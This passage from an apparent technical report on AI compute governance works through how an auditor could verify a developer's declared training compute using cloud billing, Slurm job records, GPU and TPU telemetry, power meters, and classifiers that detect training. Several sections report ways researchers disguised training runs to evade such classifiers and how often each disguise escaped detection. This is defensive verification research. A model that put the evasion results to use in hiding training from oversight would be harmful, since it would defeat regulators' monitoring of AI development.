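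They describe the theoretical budget as mainly useful for setting an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used. It sets that limit only if the calculation assumes full utilisation. At an assumed 34%, the invented run has a theoretical budget of 2.8 x 10^25 FLOP, less than the 3.3 x 10^25 that the customer declares. An auditor who treated the theoretical budget as a ceiling would wrongly conclude that the declaration was impossible. At full utilisation and 16-bit precision, the limit for the same chips and dates is 8.2 x 10^25 FLOP.

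A worked figure in the paper also needs correcting. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. With the H100's 16-bit peak rate, the calculation is:

60,000 x 7.78 million seconds x 989 trillion FLOP/s x 0.34 = 1.6 x 10^26 FLOP

About 38,000 H100s running for 90 days would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP at the assumed utilisation, rather than the 60,000 accelerators stated in the paper. The paper gives no peak rate beside its figure, which would require a peak of about 630 trillion FLOP/s per accelerator. If a provider used 60,000 as the threshold for deciding which customers to look at, it would miss a customer who passed 10^26 FLOP by running 40,000 H100s for 90 days at that utilisation.

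Heim and colleagues argue that providers should estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer could split a model's training between two providers and stay below the threshold at each. Ansari reports that the executive order's rate-based rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A rate limit that high would have covered neither the invented provider's whole fleet, which has a 16-bit peak just under it at 9.9 x 10^19, nor the declared run, which used chips with a combined peak of only 1.6 x 10^19.

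### Records from working clusters

Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on records from their own clusters. Heim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that providers collect and analyse this kind of data for business reasons. Google and Alibaba have also released some of the records as public datasets, which auditors can use for practice before asking a provider for confidential records.

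Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B is the best published guide to interruptions in a run the size of the invented one. At the rate Meta recorded, 16,000 accelerators would have about 500 interruptions in 60 days, so a single uninterrupted entry for a job of this size would be unusual. The customer may have restarted the program inside one allocation, in which case the records should contain hundreds of job steps. If there are no such steps, the auditor should ask how the run avoided the failures that Meta experienced.

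### Rebuilding the invented run

Suppose the invented customer rents 2,040 bare-metal machines, or 16,320 accelerators, for 65 days and installs its own Slurm cluster on them. It spends the first five days on tests, then starts the declared run, keeping 40 machines as spares. Slurm returns the job to the queue after each of 500 interruptions and takes six minutes on average to restart it. The accounting records then contain 501 entries for the run, averaging just under three hours each, with gaps totaling 50 hours.

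| Item | Whose record | Accelerators | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | Provider | 16,320 | 1,560 | 25.46 million |
| Declared run, 501 entries | Customer | 16,000 | 1,390 | 22.24 million |
| Test jobs | Customer | Varies | Varies | 1.60 million |
| Machines without a job | By subtraction | Varies | Varies | 1.62 million |

The developer declared 16,000 accelerators for 60 days, or 23.04 million chip-hours, which is 0.8 million more than the total in the run's entries. The 50 hours of gaps account for the whole difference, because the developer counted 60 full days. For the declared 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP to be correct, utilisation during the allocated hours must have been about 41% instead of 40%. This is plausible, but the entries don't confirm it. An auditor who did not request the duplicate entries would have found only the last entry. If that entry lasted three hours,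 it would cover 48,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the run.

Without the customer's database, the auditor has only the first row. At 40% utilisation, the whole rental would yield 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, about 10% more than declared. Full 16-bit speed would yield at most 9.1 x 10^25 FLOP, so the customer cannot have passed the Californian threshold on these machines at that precision. The auditor can therefore use the provider's bill to confirm that the declaration is possible and to put an upper limit on any understatement. But the bill would be the same if the customer had trained two models side by side on 8,000 accelerators each and declared them as one.

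The customer's entries would probably reveal two such runs if each had its own job, because each job's machine list would show 1,000 machines. If both ran as steps inside one allocation, the job entry would still show 2,000 machines, and the auditor would have to examine the steps. At 40% utilisation, the test jobs would have used 2.3 x 10^24 FLOP, equal to 7% of the declared total. Whether they belong in the total depends on the European Commission's exemption for experiments, and a job might have "test" in its name whether or not it is exempt.

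The provider may be able to corroborate part of the customer's database even though it did not run the scheduler. Slurm stores the name of the machine that caused each hardware failure, and the provider has to repair or replace broken machines, so a failure listed on a given day should often have a matching repair in the provider's maintenance records. The auditor would need a list linking the customer's machine names to the provider's serial numbers, and software crashes would have no matching repairs. A few dozen matches spread over the 60 days would still be good evidence that the customer was using those machines when it said it was.

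## What accelerator telemetry shows

Job entries and bills record the number of chips and the hours they ran, but not utilisation, the last quantity in the hardware formula. An auditor can estimate utilisation from telemetry, the readings of sensors and counters on the accelerators. Engineers collect telemetry to find slow or faulty chips, so an auditor has to convert most of the readings before using them to estimate FLOP.

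### What an Nvidia chip measures

Two pieces of Nvidia software supply most of the readings. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) comes with the driver, the software an operating system uses to control the chip. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds metrics from hardware counters, which count activity in individual parts of the chip.

| Reading | Software | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | NVML | Share of time in which any program was running on the chip |
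| Memory utilization | NVML | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used, power, temperature, clock speeds | NVML | The chip's current state |
| PCIe traffic | NVML, DCGM | Data exchanged with the rest of the machine |
| SM activity | DCGM | Share of the chip's multiprocessors that have work, averaged over time |
| Tensor activity | DCGM | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, which multiply tables of numbers, were active |
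| DRAM activity | DCGM | Share of clock cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory |
| NVLink traffic | DCGM | Data exchanged with other accelerators over Nvidia's fast links |

Collecting the basic readings barely slows a job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine NVML signals once a second on nine GPU models to build a classifier that recognises training, and report no measurable slowdown. Detailed profilers, which examine each program on the chip separately, slow jobs far more. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time of one such method at 1,200 to 5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long, which no developer could accept for a 60-day run.

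An auditor has to work with averages. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for DCGM's counters, each value is an average over an interval and does not identify the program or instruction that produced it.

### "GPU utilization" measures busy time

GPU utilization is the best-known reading and the easiest to misunderstand. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a sample period in which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. The percentage does not depend on how much of the chip the kernels occupy or how much arithmetic they do.

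An A100, for example, divides its work among 108 multiprocessors. A kernel that kept one of them continuously busy would produce a GPU utilization of 100% and an SM activity below 1%. SM activity can be misleading too, because a multiprocessor waiting for data from memory still counts as active. NVIDIA considers SM activity of at least 80% necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

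GPU utilization may overstate busy time. A user on Nvidia's developer forum reported in *Why the utilization from kernel activity records is not equal to GPU* that it was always higher than the busy time they had calculated from records of individual kernels. This is one user's observation, but it is another reason not to treat the utilization figure as precise.

Using GPU utilization in the hardware formula can produce a large error. If the hypothetical customer's accelerators were busy 98% of the time and its engineers entered that figure as the utilization, they would declare 8.0 x 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 x 10^25. An auditor who sees a utilization above about 60% should ask which counter it came from. GPU utilization is more useful for ruling out training, since accelerators that stayed near 0% for a week cannot have been training that week.

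### From tensor activity to FLOP

Nvidia's chips do most of the arithmetic of training in their tensor cores, so tensor activity gives a much better estimate:

C ≈ N x L x H x T x F

As before, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds and H is the peak rate. T is the average tensor activity, and F is the chip's actual clock speed divided by the speed its maker assumed when stating the peak rate. The formula includes F because tensor activity is a share of clock cycles, and a chip that slows down to limit its heat or power completes fewer cycles per second.

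An example in Nvidia's documentation illustrates the size of this correction. A test program that does only 16-bit tensor arithmetic ran on an A100 at about 253 trillion FLOP/s, while DCGM showed a tensor activity of 93%. Multiplying that percentage by the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s gives 290 trillion, which is 15% above the program's actual rate. A reduced clock speed could explain the gap, but the example doesn't include clock readings. Nvidia distributes the test program with DCGM, so an auditor could run it on a sample of the provider's chips and measure the ratio of actual to estimated FLOP/s.

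Tensor activity does not distinguish between an activity of 20% caused by a fifth of the chip working constantly and one caused by the whole chip working a fifth of the time. For estimating FLOP this makes no difference, because the total is the same. Several other limitations do matter:

- **Precision.** Because of the H100's doubled 8-bit rate, a tensor activity of 50% at full clock speed could mean 495 trillion FLOP/s or 990 trillion. The auditor needs the customer's training settings to know which, and many runs mix the two.
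- **Sparsity.** If the chip skips half the numbers in a table because they are zeros, an estimate from tensor activity covers only the operations it performed, while a developer that counts every parameter would declare about twice as much for that part of the model. The chip skips only zeros that fit a fixed pattern and multiplies the rest like any other number. Some software pads short texts with empty tokens to make them equally long, and this padding raises tensor activity without adding to the training data.
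- **Repeated work.** Tensor activity includes recomputation and any steps the job repeats after a crash. If the software recomputes the whole forward pass, an accurate estimate from the counters could be a third higher than an honest declaration.
- **Other arithmetic.** Some operations run outside the tensor cores, so the estimate misses them. The error is small for language models, since an H100's ordinary arithmetic units have less than a tenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate.

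Gaps in the data can also cause errors. DCGM cannot read its counters while an engineer uses certain other Nvidia tools. The engineer has to pause collection, and DCGM then stores blank values for every accelerator it monitors on that machine. On some chips, DCGM also cannot read all the counters at once and has to alternate between them, which produces false zeros if the operator samples too often. An auditor who counted blanks or false zeros as idle time would underestimate the run's compute.

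### TPUs

Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* lists a similar pair of readings for Google's TPUs. Duty cycle is the share of a five-second period in which the chip was busy, and it has the same weakness as Nvidia's GPU utilization. TensorCore utilization is closer to what an auditor wants, but Google defines it as the percentage of operations that are TensorCore operations, which is not obviously the same as a share of the chip's peak rate. An auditor would have to ask Google how to convert it into FLOP.

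The library samples TensorCore utilization for 10 microseconds every second, and users cannot change this. Over 60 days, this gives only 52 seconds of observation per chip. The average should still be reliable because it comes from about five million samples spread over the run, but the samples could significantly misrepresent a few minutes of unusual activity on a single chip.

Google's developer tools provide more direct measurements. *Advanced TPU Optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a viewer that converts raw counters into percentages for each part of the chip. Its example shows an average of 7.3% for the data path of the matrix unit, which does the multiplication. Developers use such tools to find out why a program is slow, so the results are unlikely to cover a whole training run.

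Google has an advantage over other providers because it designs the chip and operates the cloud. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* describes a monitoring service that automatically collects metrics from TPUs and the virtual machines that use them. *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a newer collection program that runs inside the customer's system, labels each reading with the customer's project, zone and machine, and can send it to Google's monitoring database. If it does, Google holds a copy of the telemetry, but that copy is complete only if the program keeps running.

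### Who can read what

Reading DCGM's counters on Nvidia hardware requires operating-system administrator rights, which the provider holds on a shared cluster and the customer holds on a rented machine.

| Arrangement | What the customer can read | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster run by the provider | Whatever the provider makes available | All NVML and DCGM readings |
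| Whole machine, customer's own software | All NVML and DCGM readings | Power, network ports, management controller |
| Virtual machine with its own accelerators | All NVML and DCGM readings | Power, network ports, management controller |
| Virtual machine in confidential mode | No performance counters | Power, network ports, basic card health |

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer that runs on a real one, the host. The provider controls the host but typically can't use NVML there. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) explains that the host typically has only a placeholder driver, which hides the GPU from the host's operating system so that the virtual machine can use it. A full driver on the host could make the GPU unavailable to the customer. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the host can still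 reach the GPU's control registers and memory, but a provider would have to collect activity data this way without Nvidia's usual monitoring tools.

A provider can also divide one GPU into as many as seven partitions for different customers, and DCGM can measure each partition separately. In Nvidia's example, two partitions each had tensor activity of 95%, but the figure for the whole GPU was 82% because the partitions did not cover all of it. Large training runs use whole GPUs, so partitioning matters mainly when an auditor tries to account for the rest of the fleet.

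Confidential computing removes much of the remaining evidence. In this mode, the hardware encrypts the customer's data outside the chips and blocks the provider from reading it inside them. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the H100 disables its activity counters because they could reveal something about the customer's work. Gu and colleagues add that the mode blocks the host from most of the control registers it could otherwise reach. An auditor could still see how many accelerators a customer had and for how long, but could no longer use tensor activity to estimate FLOP.

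A separate mode for software developers keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, the check customers use to confirm that the chip is in a secure state, so the mode isn't a convenient solution for audits. The provider chooses the mode because NVIDIA places the controls on the host.

For now, the largest runs are unlikely to use confidential mode. According to the August 2025 release notes for NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions* (NVIDIA, 2025), the mode supported one GPU per virtual machine, or eight in a variant for H100-type chips that left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Neither option supported direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card. A run on 2,000 machines constantly exchanges data and normally relies on such transfers, so confidential mode would have slowed it considerably. Later versions may remove these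 limits, and auditors would then lose the counters for the runs they care about most.

### Measuring from outside the customer's system

A provider that cannot run software on the customer's machines can still measure their power use and network traffic. Power equipment in the racks can meter each machine or group of machines, and network switches count the data that passes through each port. Neither measurement depends on the customer's software or on the accelerator's mode.

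Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that technicians use for remote repairs. According to Nertney, it can normally reach the machine's temperature and power controls, an inventory of its GPUs and their performance counters, among other things. In confidential mode, the H100 gives the controller only the general health of the card. The inventory may be the most valuable of these to an auditor, who can use it to confirm independently of the scheduler which accelerators are in which machine.

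Power readings can show when a machine was busy and provide a check on the customer's figures. They cannot replace measurements of tensor activity, because a chip can draw a lot of power while moving data, and the relation between watts and FLOP changes with the precision and the program. Rahman and Tajdari did this kind of check on a small scale, comparing one desktop GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug during 49 workloads. A provider could do the same with the meters in its racks, after allowing for the power used by processors, fans and other parts.

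### Storage and retention

At one reading per second, 16,000 accelerators produce about 83 billion readings of each signal in 60 days. The nine NVML signals plus tensor activity, DRAM activity and NVLink traffic in both directions make 13 signals, or 1.1 trillion values. Storing each value with its own timestamp would take about 17 terabytes. Monitoring databases can compress this data because neighbouring values are often similar. At two bytes per value, the total would be just over 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk, and the same data for all the provider's 100,000 accelerators would take less than 14 terabytes.

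Storage is therefore not a serious obstacle, but operators often collect less than this and delete it quickly. DCGM samples its counters once a second by default, while *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the cluster setup toolkit Omnia, gives a default of ten seconds. Some systems do not collect tensor activity unless it is turned on. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to do this in Run:ai, the company's software for managing AI clusters, where tensor activity is not one of the standard metrics. If an operator leaves it off, GPU utilization may be the best measure the auditor has.

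Omnia stores its readings in VictoriaMetrics, a database that deletes data after one month unless the operator chooses a longer period. Prometheus, a widely used alternative, keeps data for 15 days by default. With either default, the readings from the first weeks of a 60-day run would be deleted before the run ended, and an auditor who arrived six months later would find none of them. The bills would still exist, and the job entries, the provider's power records and the developer's own training logs might too.

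Keeping summaries would solve most of this problem. Hourly averages of all 13 signals for the invented run come to 300 million values, or about 5 gigabytes uncompressed. They are nearly as good as the original readings for estimating FLOP, because the estimate depends on averages. However, they lose the second-by-second patterns that help distinguish training from other work. A regulator could also ask for the full data before it disappears. In Europe, it could do so as soon as a developer gives notice that a model will pass the threshold.

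### The error band for the invented run

Suppose the invented customer kept its telemetry and gives it to the auditor. During the 1,390 hours in the run's job entries, GPU utilization averaged 98% and tensor activity 50%. The auditor runs Nvidia's test program on a sample of the accelerators and finds that they perform 90% of the arithmetic implied by tensor activity and the data sheet, give or take 5%. If all the arithmetic was 16-bit, the accelerators performed about 3.6 x 10^25 operations. The customer's settings and logs show that recomputation and restarts added about 8% to the necessary work, which leaves 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP, the declared amount.

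How precise this result is depends on which pieces of evidence the auditor has:

| Evidence, each row adding to the last | Possible training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Job entries | Up to 1.6 x 10^26 |
| GPU utilization | Up to 1.6 x 10^26 |
| Tensor activity and the test program | 2.4 to 7.5 x 10^25 |
| Proof that the arithmetic was 16-bit | 2.4 to 3.7 x 10^25 |
| Settings and logs on repeated work | 3.1 to 3.5 x 10^25 |

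The lower limit of 2.4 x 10^25 assumes that the software recomputed every forward pass and lost another 5% of its work to restarts. The estimate in the last row could be off by about 7% in either direction, much less than the 30% the Commission accepts from developers. The third row is already enough to answer the main legal questions about this run, because it shows that the run was above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the Californian one of 10^26, whatever precision the customer used. The job entries could not establish this.

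These ranges assume that the readings are genuine, but on bare-metal machines the readings come from the customer's own software. The provider can partly check them against its own power meters. A large training job stops on every machine when one fails, so each of the 500 interruptions should appear as a simultaneous drop in power on all 2,000 machines, at a time that matches the customer's job entries. If the customer had trained two models side by side on 1,000 machines each, most of the drops would affect only half the machines. The provider would need power readings at least every minute or two to see these drops, because a six-minute stop changes an hourly average by no more than a tenth.

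## Telling training from other work

Tensor activity shows how much arithmetic an accelerator did, but inference uses the same multiplications as training. This matters little for the 16,000 accelerators that the user in the invented declaration says were training, but the auditor has to find out what kind of work the other 84,000 did. Workload classification means inferring the type of work from records or measurements, above all whether a job was training. Researchers usually do this with a classifier, a program that learns from recordings of jobs whose type is already known. The best published classifiers are right about 97 or 98% of the time on one chip or one machine. On a whole fleet, the remaining 2 or 3% amounts to thousands of accelerators.

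### Physical signs of training

Training on a text takes about three times as many operations as processing it with a finished model, because training includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove these extra operations, since a model that skips the backward pass does not learn. But an auditor who sees only energy use does not know how much text the chip processed, so training on one text may look like running a finished model on three.

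Total energy is a weak guide even to the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could not rule out (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster format. The figure fell to 6% only under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the auditor re-run the declared work.

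Classifiers therefore depend mostly on how the readings change over time. After each backward pass, training software adjusts the model's parameters, a step called the optimizer update, which inference doesn't have. This step mainly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power drops briefly.

Chips that train a model together also have to exchange gradients, the adjustments each has calculated, before they can continue. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so the whole cluster's power use falls, then rises again when the exchange ends. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses published estimates that this happens about once a second and cuts power by about 30% each time. On a single A100, the swing was only a few watts out of 370. The exchange also produces heavy network traffic, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways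 to verify AI agreements, notes that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. A provider can measure it at its own switches, but an outside observer cannot see it.

Training also puts a steady load on the same chips for weeks, whereas the load on a chatbot rises and falls with its users. This sign is the least reliable of the four because running a finished model over millions of stored documents also produces a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such work may even have a cycle like that of training.

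A snapshot of a chip's activity is not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training AI work on an H100 and compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic with that of training. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was within the training range.

### Classifying from the chip's own readings

In 2022, MIT researchers released labelled records from the university's Supercloud cluster as a public challenge, and classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on them. Rahman and Tajdari set out to test what happens when users try to hide what they are running, which nobody in the MIT data was doing.

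The researchers recorded the nine NVML signals during 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. There were 867 training jobs, 421 of which the researchers had disguised, 352 inference jobs, and 185 other jobs such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. All the jobs together took 117 GPU-hours, equal to about four seconds of the hypothetical fleet's capacity.

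The classifier calculates 166 statistics from each 30 seconds of readings, such as the average power, how quickly memory fills up and how regularly the power pattern repeats. It uses two random forests, each of which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. The first classifies whether a job is AI work, and the second classifies whether the AI work is training. The second ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so a developer cannot disguise training just by running a chip at the levels typical of inference.

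The classifier labeled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The researchers also tested it on undisguised jobs from GPU models left out of its training data, one model at a time, and its accuracy was above 99% for all nine. The training data probably still included many of the same programs running on other GPUs, which suggests that unfamiliar programs cause more of its errors than unfamiliar chips do.

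Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, for five rounds. The table's last column is the most relevant to an audit because it gives detection rates for disguises the retrained classifier had not seen.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
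| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After training on a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. The average for unseen disguises was 95%, or 92% including the fifth round. Rahman and Tajdari describe that round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier and designing a training run to evade it. An auditor who relies on a classifier therefore has a reason to keep it confidential, although Rahman and Tajdari published theirs so that others could try to defeat it.

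The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, since nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results partly to traffic on Nvidia's fast links between GPUs. But none of their nine signals measures those links, so the classifier could only have detected this traffic through its effects on other readings. An auditor with DCGM's link counters might do better.

Several disguises also made the CPU work much harder. In the smart-plug tests, the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts during these runs, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs. NVML does not report this extra power, but a wall meter measures it, so a provider could use its rack meters to detect some of the disguised training that the classifier misses. All of these detection rates assume that the NVML readings are genuine.

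### Classifying from the power supply

An auditor can measure the current flowing into a chip instead of relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100, and took ten million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

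Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier built with examples of the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixes small updates into a large amount of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during an update, and detection rose to at least 98%. The rule added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

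The disguises made training 28 to 69% slower than ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. If a large run slowed by the same proportion, a developer that could pass the European threshold in 60 days with 4,900 accelerators at 40% utilisation would need about 6,800 to 16,000 to pass it in the same time. The disguised run would therefore be much easier to notice in the provider's bills.

Fitting a probe to every accelerator would be a large project, so Kimpson and colleagues studied whether one meter could detect training from a data centre's total power draw. In their simulations, a program that follows the once-a-second cycle detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Readings every minute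 or two would reveal a job's interruptions but are much too slow to detect training this way.

The method is a poor fit for the invented provider. Its data centre already contains a declared training run, which would set off the detector continuously. Kimpson and colleagues mostly simulated one job using 90% of the AI power, and the smallest share they tested was 20%. A hidden run on 4,900 accelerators would use about 5%. The provider would need separate meters for each customer or group of racks. The researchers have not yet tested their method on measurements from a real cluster.

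### Checking only for departures from declared work

All of these methods look for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead modelled only the permitted work. The auditor records readings from the declared jobs on the operator's chips, then raises an alarm whenever later readings differ. The auditor doesn't have to predict how a developer might disguise training, because a disguised run raises the alarm unless it looks like the declared work, even if it looks nothing like training.

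Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text with a language model of 168 million parameters. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. More than eight of those hours were idle time, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip.

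The weak point is the reference recording. If the auditor forgets to record one kind of declared work, the system may raise so many false alarms that the mistake is immediately obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the system was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. But the system also uses some of the recordings to set how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson included idling only in those recordings, the system accepted very unusual readings. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working properly.

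An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the auditor makes the recordings. In one of Kimpson's tests, training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level, and the system no longer detected the best-hidden run. It still flagged ordinary training, so testing it with an ordinary training job would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recording, spread it over several days and test the system with training that closely resembles the permitted work. Spreading it out matters because, with a short reference from one day, the system flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

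This approach requires the operator to declare everything it runs. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and Kimpson's system was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The approach might suit a data centre that has promised to run only one company's inference service. The invented provider's customers can run whatever they like, and most declare nothing, so the system would be in alarm nearly all the time.

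*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* applies the same idea to declared training, using a check fitted only to power readings from training Llama models on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to this reference. Inference and the training of an image-recognition model were further away, and BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. An auditor could use such a check to test whether the customer's 16,000 accelerators were training a language model as declared, but not to search the rest of the fleet for other kinds of training.

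### False flags on 84,000 accelerators

Suppose none of the 84,000 accelerators outside the declared run is training, and the auditor applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to all of them. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,600 accelerators in every 30-second window, or 7.4 million false flags a day.

Suppose one customer is secretly training on 4,900 of these accelerators. The classifier would flag nearly all of them and about 2,400 others, so a third of the flags would be false. If the hidden run used only 500 accelerators, five flags in six would be false. The auditor could demand more certainty before flagging an accelerator, but would then miss more training.

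Judging whole machines instead of single accelerators should help, because a large training job uses all the accelerators in a machine at once. If the auditor flagged a machine only when the classifier flagged at least five of its eight accelerators, and the errors were independent, the chance of a false flag would fall from 3.06% to about 1.4 in a million. The 10,500 machines outside the declared run would then produce about one false flag every half hour. Counting only machines that look like they are training for most of a day would remove practically all of these.

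The errors are not independent, however. The eight accelerators usually run copies of the same program, and a program that confuses the classifier now will probably still confuse it a minute later. If n readings have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth only this many independent readings:

n / (1 + (n - 1) x r)

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If the correlation between windows is 0.1, they provide as much information as about ten independent windows, and if it is 0.5, as much as about two.

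Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that the correlation is high. Accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% at every window length they tried, from 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors were random noise, the longer windows should have removed most of them. Kimpson found a more extreme example when he applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings. The one trained to recognise disguises labelled every window of legitimate prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of these windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, but an auditor would face such differences too.

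In the extreme case, a false-positive rate of 3.06% means that the classifier flags the same 2,600 accelerators in every window for 60 days. More data would not clear them, but they would belong to a limited number of customers, and the auditor could ask each one what it was running. The number flagged also depends on what customers run. If a tenth of the 84,000 accelerators were processing prompts and the classifier made the mistake Kimpson observed, it would flag 8,400 accelerators from that group alone.

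Training that is missed once can likewise keep being missed. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long training runs using the best disguise they found, which varied the amount of work in each training step. Their method combined the evidence from all the five-minute windows and detected 44% of the runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would not have detected them however long it continued. A small model trained with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

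Billing records can greatly reduce the number of customers to check before any classification starts. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours. The 84,000 accelerators provide 121 million chip-hours in 60 days, so at most 43 customers can each have used that many. At 8-bit speed, the limit is 86 customers. When looking for a run under one account with one provider, the auditor could classify these customers' work first and ignore thousands of smaller customers. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of the customers checked would produce only one to three false leads.

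### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because most of the chips involved may never update a model. A developer can split the work between two groups of accelerators. One group attempts tasks by generating text, which is physically inference, while the other learns from those attempts by performing backward passes and updating the parameters. The second group periodically sends the updated parameters to the first.

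Suppose the invented customer's 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP came entirely from such a process, and that the customer kept one attempt in eight, and so used 16 operations to generate text for every 6 used to learn from it. The accelerators that update the model would account for only 9 x 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. If the generating and updating accelerators had the same utilisation, 11,600 of the 16,000 would be generating text. The real number would probably be higher, because memory speed limits text generation and keeps those chips further below their peak rate.

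A classifier that labels those 11,600 accelerators as inference correctly describes what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson count a recording as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update, and the generating chips perform none. However, the European Commission's rule on synthetic data seems to cover these attempts. If it does, the label is wrong for the purpose of a legal threshold, and an auditor who added up only the accelerators labelled as training would miss nearly three quarters of the compute.

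None of the three studies tested this arrangement. Rahman and Tajdari came closest, with a model that kept learning while it served requests. Their classifier detected it every time, but every GPU in that test took part in the training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only while the model was reading prompts, so their classifier was never trained or tested on text generation. Kimpson did record text generation, but with a very small model on one GPU.

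The connection between the two groups is probably better evidence than the behaviour of any single chip. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the developer has to send it to the generating machines repeatedly during training. Machines that serve the public need a new copy only when the developer releases a new version or starts more machines. They also exchange messages with users outside the data centre, while the generating machines mostly send their text to other machines inside it. A provider could look for both differences at its network switches without reading the traffic's contents. The scheduler records might show the two groups as one job, although a developer can also run them as separate jobs for ordinary technical reasons.

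### Clusters of thousands of chips

The largest real machine in any of these experiments had eight GPUs, as many as each of the 2,000 machines in the declared run. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect training on many machines to remain easy to recognise because the machines have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this. In a large run, different machines may also hold different parts of the model and be busy at different times, so a classifier that works well on a machine holding the whole model might do worse on one holding only a part.

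Rahman and Tajdari's collection of ordinary work also left out inference services with many simultaneous users and large data-processing jobs, both of which are common in cloud data centres. They tested only Nvidia chips and only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. A developer with custom low-level programs might hide training better. Because the false-positive rate depends so much on the mix of jobs, the 3.06% measured on their collection may be far too low or too high for a real provider.

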